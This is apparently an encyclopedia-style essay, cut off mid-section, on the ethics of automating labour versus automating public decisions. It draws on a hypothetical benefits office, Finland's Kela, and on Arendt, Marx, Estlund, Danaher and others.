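# The Ethics of Automating Work and of Automating Decisions

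## What it means to automate labour, decisions and actions

The ethics of automation deals with what people gain and lose when machines take over things people used to do. One recurring loss is that of a job, and with it a wage and usually some skill and standing. The other is the loss of a say, when a machine decides a matter that a person, or a public body answerable to citizens, used to decide. Scholars have often treated the two separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* discusses employment in one section and automated decision systems in another, where it quotes the philosopher John Danaher's complaint that such systems "constrain and limit opportunities for human participation". Kvalnes (2019), in *Automation and Ethics*, names both mass unemployment and lack of control over decision procedures in one sentence listing dangers,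 but leaves open how they are related. Whether the two losses are different moral problems depends a good deal on what the machine has replaced.

### Labour, decision, action

Labour, or work, is activity that people do to meet their needs or earn a living, whether with their hands or their heads. Decision-making is settling which option to take, with the authority to settle it for oneself or for others. Action is carrying a choice out in the world. (The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who divided human activity into labour, work and action, kept the last word for speech and deeds among equals.)

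Most jobs combine labour, decisions and actions. A taxi driver works for the fare, decides when to pull out and turns the wheel, so a self-driving taxi automates all three. Other activities involve only some of them. A dishwashing machine takes over labour without making decisions for anyone. Voting is a decision but not paid labour; it belongs to a person's political voice, the recognised part that each citizen has in making collective decisions.

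Jones (2022), in *Labour, Work, and Automation*, criticises writers on the future of work for forecasting what will happen to work in general from a narrow set of cases, often factories and service jobs. Jones defines automation as the enclosure of a task from further human intervention, and separates "labour", which serves biological necessity, from "work", though ordinary usage does not. The definition of automation also applies well to decisions. A spreadsheet on a clerk's desk automates the arithmetic, but the clerk still settles the claim. A machine decides the claim when its output settles the matter without anyone having to agree first. A very simple rule is enough for this, and the machine does not need a mind.

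In decision support, by contrast, a machine advises and a person with real power to disagree decides. Jones recalls that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, came to favour "human plus machine" chess. A player who consults the computer and then picks the move has decision support. The hard part of the definition is "real power". To have it, a clerk needs time to read the case and the freedom to disagree without being penalised. If the manager records every disagreement as an error, the office has automated the decision, even though the clerk still signs it.

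Even when a machine fully replaces a person, people are usually still involved earlier, when someone writes the rule it follows. Kvalnes reports that a Mercedes-Benz director seemed to announce that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants' lives first. The company had to retract the statement because such choices belong to public authorities. Whoever programs the cars makes in advance, for all of them, a choice that a driver would have made once, in a panic, for one car.

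### A benefits office in three stages

A hypothetical benefits office has 200 clerks, each working eight hours a day, and receives 1,000 claims daily. That allows an average of 96 minutes of work per claim: about 29 for filing forms, 12 for deciding, and 55 for everything else, such as chasing documents, answering the telephone, stopping payments and collecting debts.

In stage one, a machine takes over filing the forms, and 60 posts disappear. The other 140 clerks still read and decide every claim. This is almost purely automation of labour. Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, similarly uses software to put incoming documents into the right format for its benefit specialists. But sorting can sometimes amount to deciding. If a machine files a letter of appeal under general correspondence, the claimant may lose the chance to appeal.

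In stage two the machine decides the claims. Deciding took 12 of every 96 minutes, equivalent to 25 posts and less than half the time filing took. Yet the clerks now have no authority over any claim. The number of posts lost is therefore a poor guide to how much authority the clerks have lost, and an office could pass through this stage without dismissing anyone.

In Finland, the benefits agency Kela publishes a list of the decisions that its systems make without human input. They include awarding child benefit, cancelling a benefit when a register shows that the recipient has died, and denying social assistance to an applicant who has sent no bank statements, provided nothing else in the case prevents automated processing. The systems apply fixed rules drawn from legislation, with no rules based on machine learning or statistical modelling, and Kela automates only what it regards as indisputable.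 Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), which collects Finnish news in plain language, reports that the law forbids the full automation of discretionary benefits and gives social assistance as an example. Decisions about social assistance must then be split between fixed rules and human discretion, since a machine may refuse an applicant who sent no bank statements, but a person has to weigh the needs of an applicant who sent them.

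In stage three the machine also stops payments and collects debts. Before this stage, a wrong decision had no effect until a clerk acted on it, and the clerk might notice that the claimant was in hospital, or telephone first. Now no one checks the decision before it affects the claimant's bank account, and the rent may fall due before any appeal is heard. Real benefits systems have pursued people for money they did not owe. Kela automates part of this stage. When a student's income exceeds the annual limit, its system automatically issues a proposal to recover the student aid. If the student does not ask for a review, the proposed decision becomes final without the signature it would once have needed from a clerk. Collecting the money is not among the decisions on Kela's list.

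### The two losses held apart

Across the stages, people lose both posts and authority as the machine takes on more. To separate these losses, we can return to the full staff of 200 and independently vary whether the clerks keep their posts and whether people or a machine decide the claims.

Accuracy has to be the same in every cell of the table. Suppose that the office always gets 95 claims in 100 right, takes equally long over them, and makes its mistakes about the same sorts of people. Real clerks and machines will not match so closely. Several of the business students whom Kvalnes and two colleagues questioned in Norway and Iceland welcomed automation because it leaves less room for bribes and fraud. That may be an excellent reason to prefer a machine, but it concerns wrong decisions, and someone who picks a cell for that reason has not yet addressed jobs or authority.

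| | The 200 clerks keep their posts | The 200 clerks lose their posts |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | Clerk: loses nothing. Claimant: keeps a human hearing. Citizen: keeps public control. | Clerk: loses income and, with the post, authority and the use of judgement. Claimant: keeps a human hearing, before a panel. Citizen: keeps public control, through the panel's appointment and duties. |
| A machine decides | Clerk: keeps income; loses authority and the use of judgement on claims. Claimant: loses a human hearing, though a clerk still answers the telephone. Citizen: keeps control of the rules at most; loses it over how officials apply them. | Clerk: loses income, authority and the use of judgement. Claimant: loses a human hearing and has no clerk to talk to. Citizen: loses the same control, and also the staff who might have reported a fault. |

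In the lower-left cell, the clerks keep their jobs and salaries but must follow the machine. An economist counting jobs would see no loss. But a clerk who once weighed a doubtful medical certificate now only reads out a result. Both clerk and claimant have lost something, because the clerk can no longer change the decision when the claimant makes a persuasive argument.

The upper-right cell reverses this. Machines do the filing, the letters and the telephone calls, all 200 clerks are dismissed, and a panel of 25 newly appointed officials decides the claims, which is enough people to give each claim the same 12 minutes as before. The claimant hardly notices a change. The clerks lose their livelihoods and also their authority, which came with the post. That authority passes to the new officials, whereas in the lower-left cell no official who handles a claim has any authority.

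An office can therefore take away a clerk's judgement and still pay the wage, but a clerk who loses the post loses both. For the claimant and the citizen, the two losses are completely separate, since neither of them depended on the clerk's salary. In the lower-right cell, both losses can also fall on the same person, because a clerk who loses the post may be a claimant within the month.

An office in the upper-right cell can move into the bottom row, from decision support to replacement, by saving labour on the deciding itself. If it cuts the panel from 25 members to five, each claim gets under two and a half minutes. If the panel also works from a machine's recommendation, its members will mostly sign what they receive. The machine has then in effect replaced them, though neither the machine nor the rule that people decide has changed.

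Having a person decide a claim also does not guarantee that the claimant will be heard by a person. Amendments passed by the Finnish parliament remove the names of Kela's specialists from its decisions, partly for staff safety (Kela, 2025). A person may still have decided the claim, but the claimant will not learn who, and may never have spoken to them. The top row of the table, by contrast, assumes a decider whom the claimant can address and who can still change the result.

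Public control is the vaguest entry in the table, because citizens control an office at several points. Parliament writes the law, officials apply it, and courts hear appeals. When a machine applies rules taken straight from a statute, Parliament still writes the law and courts still hear appeals. The difficulty is with the middle step, applying the law. On 1 June 2026 Kela began to reject automatically the bills that recipients of social assistance submit for health-care appointments they failed to cancel. According to Kela's *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen*, the Finnish document that records the change, the head of a development unit decided to introduce it, and nobody may appeal against that decision. A person whose bill the machine rejects can appeal against the rejection, but citizens can influence the choice to automate only through politics.

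Kela's recent history suggests that the two losses in the table can occur separately in practice. Its staff shrank in 2025 because it did not replace everyone who left, which Kela (2026) attributes to cuts in state funding. Kela also automated decisions over the same period, and says it can use the time saved to advise and support customers, which would put the staff concerned in the lower-left cell. It still employs 8,156 people. However, one agency's account of its own staffing is weak evidence, and automation may have made the departures easier to absorb.

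### Jobs that consist largely of deciding

Labour and decisions are easy to separate in the benefits office because clerks spend only an eighth of their day deciding. In other jobs, deciding is nearly the whole point. A judge reads, listens and writes in order to rule. If a machine makes the ruling, the remaining work is a secretary's or an usher's, so automating a judge's decisions means automating the judge's labour. A court in the lower-left cell could keep its judges on full pay, but they would no longer do the job they trained for.

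Doctors also spend much of their day deciding which illness a patient has, which test to order and whether to operate. But a doctor mostly recommends and the patient consents, so a machine can take over diagnosis without changing the patient's authority to decide. A judge doesn't need the defendant's consent to pass sentence. A doctor's authority is closer to a judge's when the doctor decides something for another person, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed or whether a hospital may hold a patient against their will.

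"Deciding" in such jobs therefore means both exercising trained judgement, which a person sells as labour like any other skill, and having authority over a decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns, such as a claimant, a defendant or a job applicant. A radiologist reading scans uses a great deal of trained judgement but has little authority over the patient. A juror has authority over a decision subject, with no training and hardly any pay. When a job combines both, as a judge's does, a machine that takes over the job takes over both, and an objection to the change may be about either.

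### How far each has gone by 2026

Machines can now do much paid work, but employees have so far handed over much less. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3% on this index, against 17.9% for its predecessor. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found in August that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. Data on automated decisions are less complete. The Selkouutiset archive reports that Kela had automated about a fifth of its decisions by February 2026 and plans to reach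 about four-fifths. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact". The Pentagon and the intelligence services do not have to report, and a count of uses does not show how many decisions a machine makes alone. Automated actions are even harder to count, though a payment can follow a decision immediately. Kela's systems already end one unemployment benefit and decide on the benefit that replaces it without a clerk.

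## The view that machines should work so that people can govern

One long-standing view holds that a society should welcome the automation of labour but resist the automation of self-government. People labour because they need what labour produces, and if a machine produces it instead, they can stop without losing anything they wanted. But they govern themselves partly for its own sake, so they would lose something even if a machine governed well in their place. Someone who holds this view would welcome the first stage of automation at the benefits office, in which a machine files the forms, as long as the 60 clerks had something else to live on. The clerks could then spend their freed time on juries, council meetings and campaigns.

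### Aristotle's shuttles and Marx's shorter day

The idea is far older than any machine that could carry it out. In *The Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work when ordered. If shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre by themselves, he says, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He means this as a defence of slavery, since shuttles do not weave by themselves and somebody has to do the weaving. This defence would fail once the tools were good enough, whereas his other defence, that some people are slaves by nature, does not depend on what tools can do. He adds that masters who can afford a steward to run the household are free to occupy themselves with philosophy or politics.

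Aristotle immediately qualifies the remark about shuttles by noting that using a shuttle produces cloth, whereas using a bed or a garment produces nothing further. He classes slaves with beds because they serve their master's life, and life consists in acting rather than producing. Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, takes him to mean that craftsmen could do without assistants but households would still need slaves. This seems to conflict with his statement, just before, that masters would not need them. The distinction still matters whatever he meant, because cooking, washing and minding children are never finished in the way a cloth is. Arendt doubted that a hundred kitchen gadgets and half a dozen robots in the cellar could replace one servant.

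Marx expressed the same hope in *Capital Vol. III* (1894). He places the production of what people need in what he calls the realm of necessity, in every society, including a socialist one. People can be freer within that realm if they control production together and spend as little effort on it as possible. But the "true realm of freedom", in which people develop their powers for their own sake, begins only where necessary labour stops, and its basic prerequisite is a shorter working day.

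Marx's arithmetic shows how higher productivity could shorten the working day. In a 12-hour day, workers might spend nine hours producing their own keep, which Marx calls necessary labour, and three working for their employer, which he calls surplus labour. If better machines cut the necessary labour to three hours, a six-hour day would still leave three hours of surplus. But the employer could instead keep the 12-hour day and collect nine hours of surplus. Whether automating labour frees time or only raises output therefore depends on who decides the working hours.

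Marx's realm of freedom covers anything people do for its own sake, including both music and government, so he does not reserve the freed time for politics. He also places some collective decisions, those about how to organise production, in the realm of necessity, and a reader who wanted only to minimise effort there might hand those decisions to a machine too. Adherents of the view therefore need to explain what is special about politics if they are to get from a shorter working day to the claim that people must go on governing, and they usually take that explanation from Arendt.

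### Labour, work and action in Arendt's sense

Arendt divides the active life into labour, work and action. Labour keeps bodies alive, and people consume its products almost immediately. They eat the bread baked today, so someone has to bake again tomorrow. Work makes lasting things, such as tables, which together form a stable world that outlives the people who made it. Action takes place directly between people rather than through things. Villagers who argue about who may use a well and agree to open it to everyone are acting in her sense.

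Action depends on what she calls plurality, the fact that people are all human but no two are the same. If people were identical, anyone could predict what the villagers would say, and hearing them would be pointless. Action also depends on each person's capacity to begin something unexpected. So although one baker can replace another at the oven, replacing a villager in the argument changes the argument.

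This is why the view treats the two kinds of automation differently. A machine that bakes good bread gives the eater everything a baker would have given. If a machine worked out the fairest arrangement for the well and put it into force, the villagers might get a better arrangement than they would have reached themselves, but none of them would have proposed anything, persuaded a neighbour or given way.

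Arendt's concept of action is much narrower than decision-making. A clerk who rejects a claim because a bank statement is missing makes a decision, but only by applying a rule to a case. Arendt complains that even presidents and prime ministers have come to think of their offices as jobs, necessary for the life of society. By her definition, most of what the 200 clerks do is not action, and a machine that takes over their decisions does not deprive them of it.

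Arendt's objection to such a machine would more likely come from her account of bureaucracy, which she describes as rule by nobody. In a large administration, each official applies rules that came from some other office, and a citizen with a grievance cannot find anyone who made the decision. She insists that this is still rule, and that it can be one of the most tyrannical kinds. In *On Violence* (1970), she explains that a tyrant is a ruler who does not have to answer for what he does, and that in a bureaucracy nobody is left who could answer.

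She was describing offices staffed by people. By her account, claimants were under rule by nobody as soon as clerks began telling them that the rules left no choice, and a machine only removes the clerk. A defender of automation could reply that if a minister publishes the rules in advance and answers for them in parliament, claimants may know better whom to blame than when 200 clerks each exercised a little discretion. That holds only if the minister does answer for them, and at Kela the head of a development unit chose to reject bills automatically.

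### Why Arendt feared what others hoped for

Although Arendt ranks action above labour, she calls the automation of labour a threatening event. She predicts that it will probably empty the factories within a few decades and free humanity from its oldest burden. The wish to escape labour is as old as recorded history, she argues, but it is coming true for people who no longer know what they wanted the freedom for. She can think of nothing worse than the prospect of "a society of laborers without labor".

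In a passage reproduced by the online archive For Work / Against Work, Arendt says that a society is one of labourers if all its members regard whatever they do mainly as a way to sustain themselves and their families, even if not all of them toil. A surgeon or a senator can be a labourer in this sense. Aristotle's slave-owner already had a use for free time, because his city honoured politics and philosophy. But a modern jobholder has learned to call everything outside the job a hobby, and may well see a council meeting that way too.

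Arendt thinks Marx was wrong to suppose that energy no longer needed for labour would go into higher activities. She expects labourers to spend their spare time consuming. In her account, labour and consumption are two stages of one process, so people whom machines relieve of labour have more time to consume. She already saw people using up chairs and tables as quickly as clothes, and clothes almost as quickly as food.

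Arendt also thought labour had value for the labourer. Smith, in *Arendt’s Anti-Humanism of Labour*, contrasts her with Georges Friedmann, a French sociologist who wanted to make factory work more humane through job rotation, training and a share in planning. On Smith's reading, Arendt would have expected very little from rotation, since every station on an assembly line demands the same fast, repetitive movements. If nobody can much improve labour, the only political choice left is how much of it people do, and that seems to favour automation. But Arendt also held that labour gives people the only lasting happiness available to them, which comes from the cycle of effort, tiredness and recovery, and automation ends that cycle by removing the effort.

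Arendt supports the distinction between labouring and governing but rejects the forecast that others attach to it. She grows more pessimistic towards the end of the book, in a passage quoted in Amor Mundi's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013). There she describes jobholders who function automatically and whose only remaining active decision is to let go of their individuality. Such people seem unlikely to take up governing once machines do their work. Arendt offers no remedy because she thinks remedies are a matter for agreement among many people, not for one author to prescribe. Margaret Canovan notes in her introduction to the book that readers who find in it a plan for a new Athens have misread it.

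### Post-work politics and "Rules Before Oracles"

Later writers mostly shared the hope without the foreboding. In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) contrasts mainstream economists, who consider work meaningful and want technology to complement it, with post-work writers, who consider work under capitalism invariably meaningless and call for full automation. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams make a well-known post-work argument in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic, and these demands depend on one another. Without the basic income, automation would produce ordinary unemployment. If the work ethic stayed as strong, people with an income but no job might still feel useless.

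Some people who want machines to do the work do not think the free time should go to politics. John Danaher worries about machines crowding citizens out of public decisions, but in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues for a future built largely on games and virtual worlds.

Waelen (2025), in *Rethinking Automation and the Future of Work with Hannah Arendt*, takes up Arendt's warning as well as her categories. Waelen argues that labour and consumption still dominate society, and adds over-consumption to the usual list of problems that automation may cause. To counter this, Waelen proposes that people value work and action, in Arendt's senses, more highly than they do now. If this is right, a country that automates before its citizens have discovered public life would risk the outcome Arendt feared.

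*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) connects automation to self-government most directly. Most of the paper deals with the computer science problem of how a program should choose the few arguments each voter sees when thousands of people submit arguments to an online poll. Towards the end, it gives a four-step argument for why this choice matters.

1. A crowd can act as one body only if it has a procedure. Rules of order settle who speaks next without settling what anyone says, so people who disagree about everything else can accept them.
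2. Lack of time has kept most people from governing themselves. Attending the assembly, sitting on juries and rotating through offices took Athenian citizens whole days, while slaves did the work. Modern voters elect someone to be the citizen for them, because they have jobs.
3. AI takes over productive labour and so removes this obstacle as no earlier technology has. An automated economy could give many people the time that slavery gave to a few, with nobody enslaved.
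4. Citizenship can therefore become a substantial and skilled activity for large numbers of people, provided that they can understand and check the tools they use for it.

If the technology that frees people's time also chooses which arguments they see, they will have the leisure of Athenian citizens but know no more than spectators. Syed and colleagues would let a language model help people express arguments, but not decide which arguments others see. Their program ranks arguments by counting endorsements and the signed links between them. It never interprets the text, and any voter can repeat the calculation. In about 17,000 simulated runs, its selections covered only about three percentage points fewer of the available reasons than a benchmark that no selection method could beat. The voters were software agents, which do not get bored or change their minds, so the result is evidence about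 the program but only weak evidence about real electorates.

People who hold this view would object to opaque models even if the models produced better results. They accept a finding by Tessler and colleagues (2024) that a model can draft statements with more common ground than those of human mediators, but they still rule out such a model for binding votes, just as one would rule out an accurate vote count that nobody could audit. They agree with Arendt that people want more from politics than good outcomes, though they care more than she did about whether citizens can check the procedure.

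There are historical grounds for doubting the second step. Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *Peasant-Citizen and Slave* (1988), argued that most Athenian citizens were farmers and craftsmen who worked for a living. If so, ordinary citizens did not depend on slavery to attend the assembly, and working people managed a good deal of self-government.

The time self-government needs also depends on its form. If a town of 10,000 workers cut its working week from 40 hours to 32, it would gain 80,000 free hours a week. An assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lot and sitting for an eight-hour day, would use 800 of them, or one per cent. A four-hour meeting of all 10,000 would use half. A town that governs itself through small assemblies is therefore hardly short of time now, and the argument in *Rules Before Oracles* matters mainly to those who want nearly everyone to take part, as Syed and colleagues do.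 In their simulation, getting one participant in ten to write down a reason, instead of one in fifty, improved coverage as much as a fivefold increase in the electorate.

### Mixed jobs and unpaid care

Arendt's three activities are hard to separate in an actual job. A nurse who changes a dressing is labouring, but may also calm a frightened patient while doing it, and that afternoon persuade a ward meeting to change the visiting hours, which looks much like action. In *Arendt among the machines*, Charlton (2025) says that painting a wall for money may be labour, whereas painting a mural on it is work, because the mural becomes part of the world people share. He concedes that most activities are blends, but defends the categories as a way to see how the mixture is shifting across a whole society.

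That defence saves the categories but makes them less useful for deciding what to automate. Employers automate tasks, and one task may involve several activities. A supporter of the view can answer that machines should change the dressings and leave the ward meeting to the nurse. But the nurse has something to say at the meeting because of the mornings spent changing dressings. Factory labour, though dull, also brought together the people who formed unions. Charlton explains that, on Arendt's account, a strike is political only in so far as the strikers are not labouring, which is an odd way to describe people whose dispute is about their labour. Some writers hold that work itself trains citizens, in which case automating it would also take away that training.

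Unpaid care fits the view even less well. Feeding a small child is labour by Arendt's definition, since it sustains life and must be repeated every day. But at supper a child also learns to talk, keep promises and put up with other people, which the child will later need to do as a citizen. A parent might gladly let a machine wash the plates but refuse to let it feed the child, although both tasks count as labour.

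Care also affects who gets the free hours. Kathi Weeks and other feminist writers have long objected that discussions of work leave out the unpaid work that people, mostly women, do at home. Suppose a man does 40 hours of paid work a week and 10 of housework and child care, while his partner does 25 and 30. He works 50 hours and she works 55. If machines take over every paid job, he is left with 10 hours and she with 30. Both have more free time, but the gap between them has grown from five hours to 20, and if men like him use theirs to attend every council meeting, men will run the council. Athens had an extreme version of this problem, because its citizens' leisure depended on the labour of women as well as slaves, none of whom could vote.

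Dividing the housework equally would close the gap, and the view allows for that, but automating paid jobs won't bring it about. If household robots did most of the cooking and cleaning, the work left to divide would be the work that parents may not want a machine to do.

### Whether free time becomes civic activity

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied what people did with sudden free time in Marienthal, a village near Vienna that depended on one textile mill. The mill closed in 1929 and 1930. When the researchers arrived in the winter of 1931, about three-quarters of the 478 families were living on unemployment relief. The team kept a file on every family, asked villagers to fill in time sheets, and compared library and club records from before and after the closure.

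The villagers had more time for public life but took less part in it. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933) reports that loans from the workers' library fell from 3,279 in 1929 to 1,666 in 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democratic Party lost about a third of its local members. Subscriptions to its main newspaper fell by 60 per cent, despite a reduced rate for the unemployed, compared with 27 per cent for a lighter paper. Many men could hardly say how they had spent the morning. The researchers remarked that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed, because the household still filled their day.

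These figures describe one village during a depression, with no comparison to a similar village where the mill stayed open. The families had lost most of their income, relief payments could run out, and nobody knew when there would be jobs again. Poverty and hopelessness may explain the withdrawal better than free time does. The library loans are still some evidence against the expectation that people will use spare hours to educate themselves, since the books were free.

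Later research covered more people. *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), by Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis, used American time diaries from 2003 to 2010 to compare states where paid hours fell by different amounts. About 30 per cent of the lost hours went to housework and similar tasks, and about 50 per cent to leisure, mostly sleep and television. The remaining fifth or so went to everything else, including education, health, child care, looking for a job and any civic activity.

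The findings on voting are mixed. Steven Rosenstone's *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982) found that unemployed Americans were less likely to vote than others. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky's *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014) found that turnout was higher where unemployment was higher. Both can be true, because most voters in a town with many job losses still have jobs and may be worried or angry enough to vote. Only the first result is about people who have more time because they are unemployed. Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff's *Off to a Bad Start* (2017) tracked the same Germans over many years, which makes it easier to separate the effects of unemployment from existing differences between people who become unemployed and people who don't. It found that people who were out of work as young adults showed less interest in politics afterwards.

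Unemployment is weak evidence about the future that post-work writers want, in which people have an income as well as free time. Basic income trials come closer, and so does the French law of 1998 that cut the standard working week from 39 hours to 35 while most people kept their jobs and pay. Henry Saffer and Karine Lamiraud, in *The Effect of Hours of Work on Social Interaction* (2012), found that the law reduced working hours but found no evidence that people spent the extra time on more social interaction. The study measured social life rather than political participation, and four hours a week is a small change. Even so, the result can't be explained by poverty, which complicates the evidence from Marienthal.

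Defenders of the view reply that how people use free time depends on institutions. Syed and colleagues say so themselves, and present their argument as a claim about what becomes possible, not as a prediction. Athens supports the reply, because even there leisure alone did not draw everyone into politics. The city paid jurors, and later paid citizens to attend the assembly. According to Arendt, its law also stripped citizenship from people who refused to take sides in factional strife. The Greek word for leisure, *skhole*, primarily meant freedom from political activity, which philosophers valued.

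Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the party, clubs and library in Marienthal lost people. One difference is that visiting the library was voluntary, whereas a juror has to appear in court on a set date. The court also needs the juror's answer and acts on it. Such institutions can probably turn free time into participation, but they do so by requiring it, and some people would rather spend their free hours on music or their children. They also do not depend on automation, since courts already summon jurors who have jobs. But automation could lower the cost. When a machine can do the juror's job for the day, the employer loses less from the absence, and a town could afford to summon far more people.

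## The view that public authority should stay in human hands

A second view holds that people subject to public authority have a claim to human decision-makers, even if a machine would put nobody out of work and would decide just as accurately. A jury, for example, gives twelve citizens a share in government, but the court sits because of the defendant, who did not ask to take part. If self-government mattered only for what it does for the people who govern, defendants would have no reason of their own to want a human judge.

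Both conditions hold in the benefits office if all 200 clerks keep their jobs and a machine decides the claims, getting the same 95 in 100 right. On this view, the claimant can still complain that the decision lacks legitimacy, which is what gives a public decision a rightful claim to obedience. A decision can be correct without being legitimate. Suppose a passer-by who knows tax law works out what a shopkeeper owes and takes that sum from the till. The sum is right, but the passer-by had no right to collect it, even if every penny goes to the treasury.

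### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund responds to an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, that is at least as old as Plato. The argument is that some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and some people can tell better than others which ones these are, so those people should rule. Defenders of democracy often deny that politics has right answers or that anyone is better at finding them. Estlund instead asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that there are right answers and is willing to grant that some people know them better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority.

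Knowing that a patient needs an operation does not give a doctor the right to operate. Political authority also requires more than knowledge. Because a state forces people to comply, Estlund requires a justification that every reasonable (he says "qualified") point of view could accept. He doubts that anyone can give one for a particular set of wise rulers, since people who agree that some citizens are wiser than others will still reasonably disagree about which ones. Even a test that looks neutral, such as a university degree, might select people who share a prejudice that nobody has noticed yet, and the harm from that prejudice might outweigh the benefit of their education.

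Estlund's case for democracy depends partly on its results. A coin toss gives every option an equal chance, but hardly anyone would want to make laws that way. He argues that democracy tends to make better decisions than chance would, and that citizens can accept this without first agreeing on who is wise.

A machine seems to avoid some of these doubts because anyone could run it on a thousand old claims and publish its score, which nobody can do for a class of wise people. But someone has to decide which answers are correct. For child benefit, officials can check most of them against the population register. For discretionary social assistance, people disagree about what an applicant needs, so a score of 95 per cent means only that the machine usually agreed with whoever marked the test. In such cases the machine's accuracy already depends on someone's authority, so that accuracy can't be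 what gives the machine authority.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies Estlund's argument to computer systems. Algocracy, a term he adapts from the sociologist A. Aneesh and uses neutrally, is government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. His concern is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind decisions they have to obey. He sets aside the common complaint that governments collect data in secret, which is about privacy. He states the argument in three lines, but it has six steps when his supporting reasons are included.

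1. Public decisions that the state enforces must be legitimate, and legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Someone who cared only about results could approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. Someone who cared only about procedure could approve a respectful process that plainly led to a bad decision.
2. A legitimate procedure allows people to take part in it and understand it. Knowing its general purpose is not enough. They must be able to examine and dispute the factors it relies on.
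3. Public bodies adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and come to defer to them.
4. The systems then tend to outgrow human understanding. Companies and governments keep some of them secret, machine learning produces rules that no person wrote, and each program interacts with many others.
5. Relying on them therefore leaves less room for people to take part in public decisions or understand them.
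6. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the results are good.

Danaher illustrates the slide with Amazon's warehouses. The company shelves goods wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. Workers understand that this saves room and time, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that citizens will end up in the same position with their government.

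The writer Evgeny Morozov is drawn to resistance, which means blocking or dismantling such systems, but Danaher doubts that it is practical or even desirable. The technology is everywhere and easy to overlook, and resisting it would mean giving up a lot of good. For example, an understaffed tax agency can find evaders by matching records that no official would have time to compare. Danaher also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that could count on human officials to favour it. Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce them.

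Danaher then considers ways to keep the systems while restoring people's part in them. Review by officials will fail wherever a system is too complex for them to follow. Where experts can follow it, courts and citizens will depend on those experts, which brings back the rule of the knowledgeable that Estlund rejected. In earlier work Danaher had proposed improving people's reasoning with drugs or implants, but he now doubts that a modest improvement would help anyone follow a system with billions of data points. Letting citizens record officials, as some campaigners want, would give citizens more data but would not help them understand the reasons for decisions.

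The last proposal is to give each citizen an AI assistant. Someone else would have to build it, and large organisations would still hold most of the data. Danaher also points to the teams of people and computers that were playing the best chess when he wrote. Top-ranked players made poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. If people must defer to the assistant to use it well, they may become mere recipients of good advice. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little, which strengthens his point. He ends by favouring some combination of human review and enhancement, but is not very confident that it will arrive in time.

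Much of the argument depends on its fourth step, which does not fit some systems. A patient reader of Kela's fixed rules could work out why a student's aid stopped, so if Kela's automation wrongs that student, the reason must be the lack of participation. The demand for understanding also counts against English criminal juries, which most supporters of this view admire. These juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and jurors who reveal their discussions commit an offence. People accept the verdicts without being able to examine them, perhaps because of who reached them.

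### Judges who could stand in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) why it might matter who makes a decision. People usually defend human judges by pointing to mistakes that machines make and humans catch. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect this defence to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that would hold even if machines made no mistakes.

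Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that, in a democracy, those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A juror who convicts someone of dangerous driving goes home under the same traffic laws and could be on trial next year. They value this arrangement because equals are judging one another and so governing themselves. It may also make the juror more careful, but the argument does not rely on better verdicts. Since a machine cannot go to prison, they conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

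Read strictly, the requirement would disqualify many people. A judge who orders a deportation may be a citizen whom no court could deport. So "could" has to mean something looser, perhaps that the judge might have been born elsewhere, and a looser requirement is harder to apply. A defender of automation might also answer that legislators live under the rules they write, so the roles are reversible even if a machine applies the rules. That answer works well for a speeding fine, where the rule settles almost everything, but poorly for a prison sentence, where so much of the judging happens in the courtroom.

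### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, based his objection on the kind of judgement a question calls for. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he separates deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation: given the rule and the facts, the answer follows, and a programmer can write the steps down. Choosing takes judgement. A person who chooses may calculate most of the way, but the last reason is that he or she chose to, and the person answers for it. (Weizenbaum's "deciding" is narrower than the ordinary word, which also covers a judge's sentence.)

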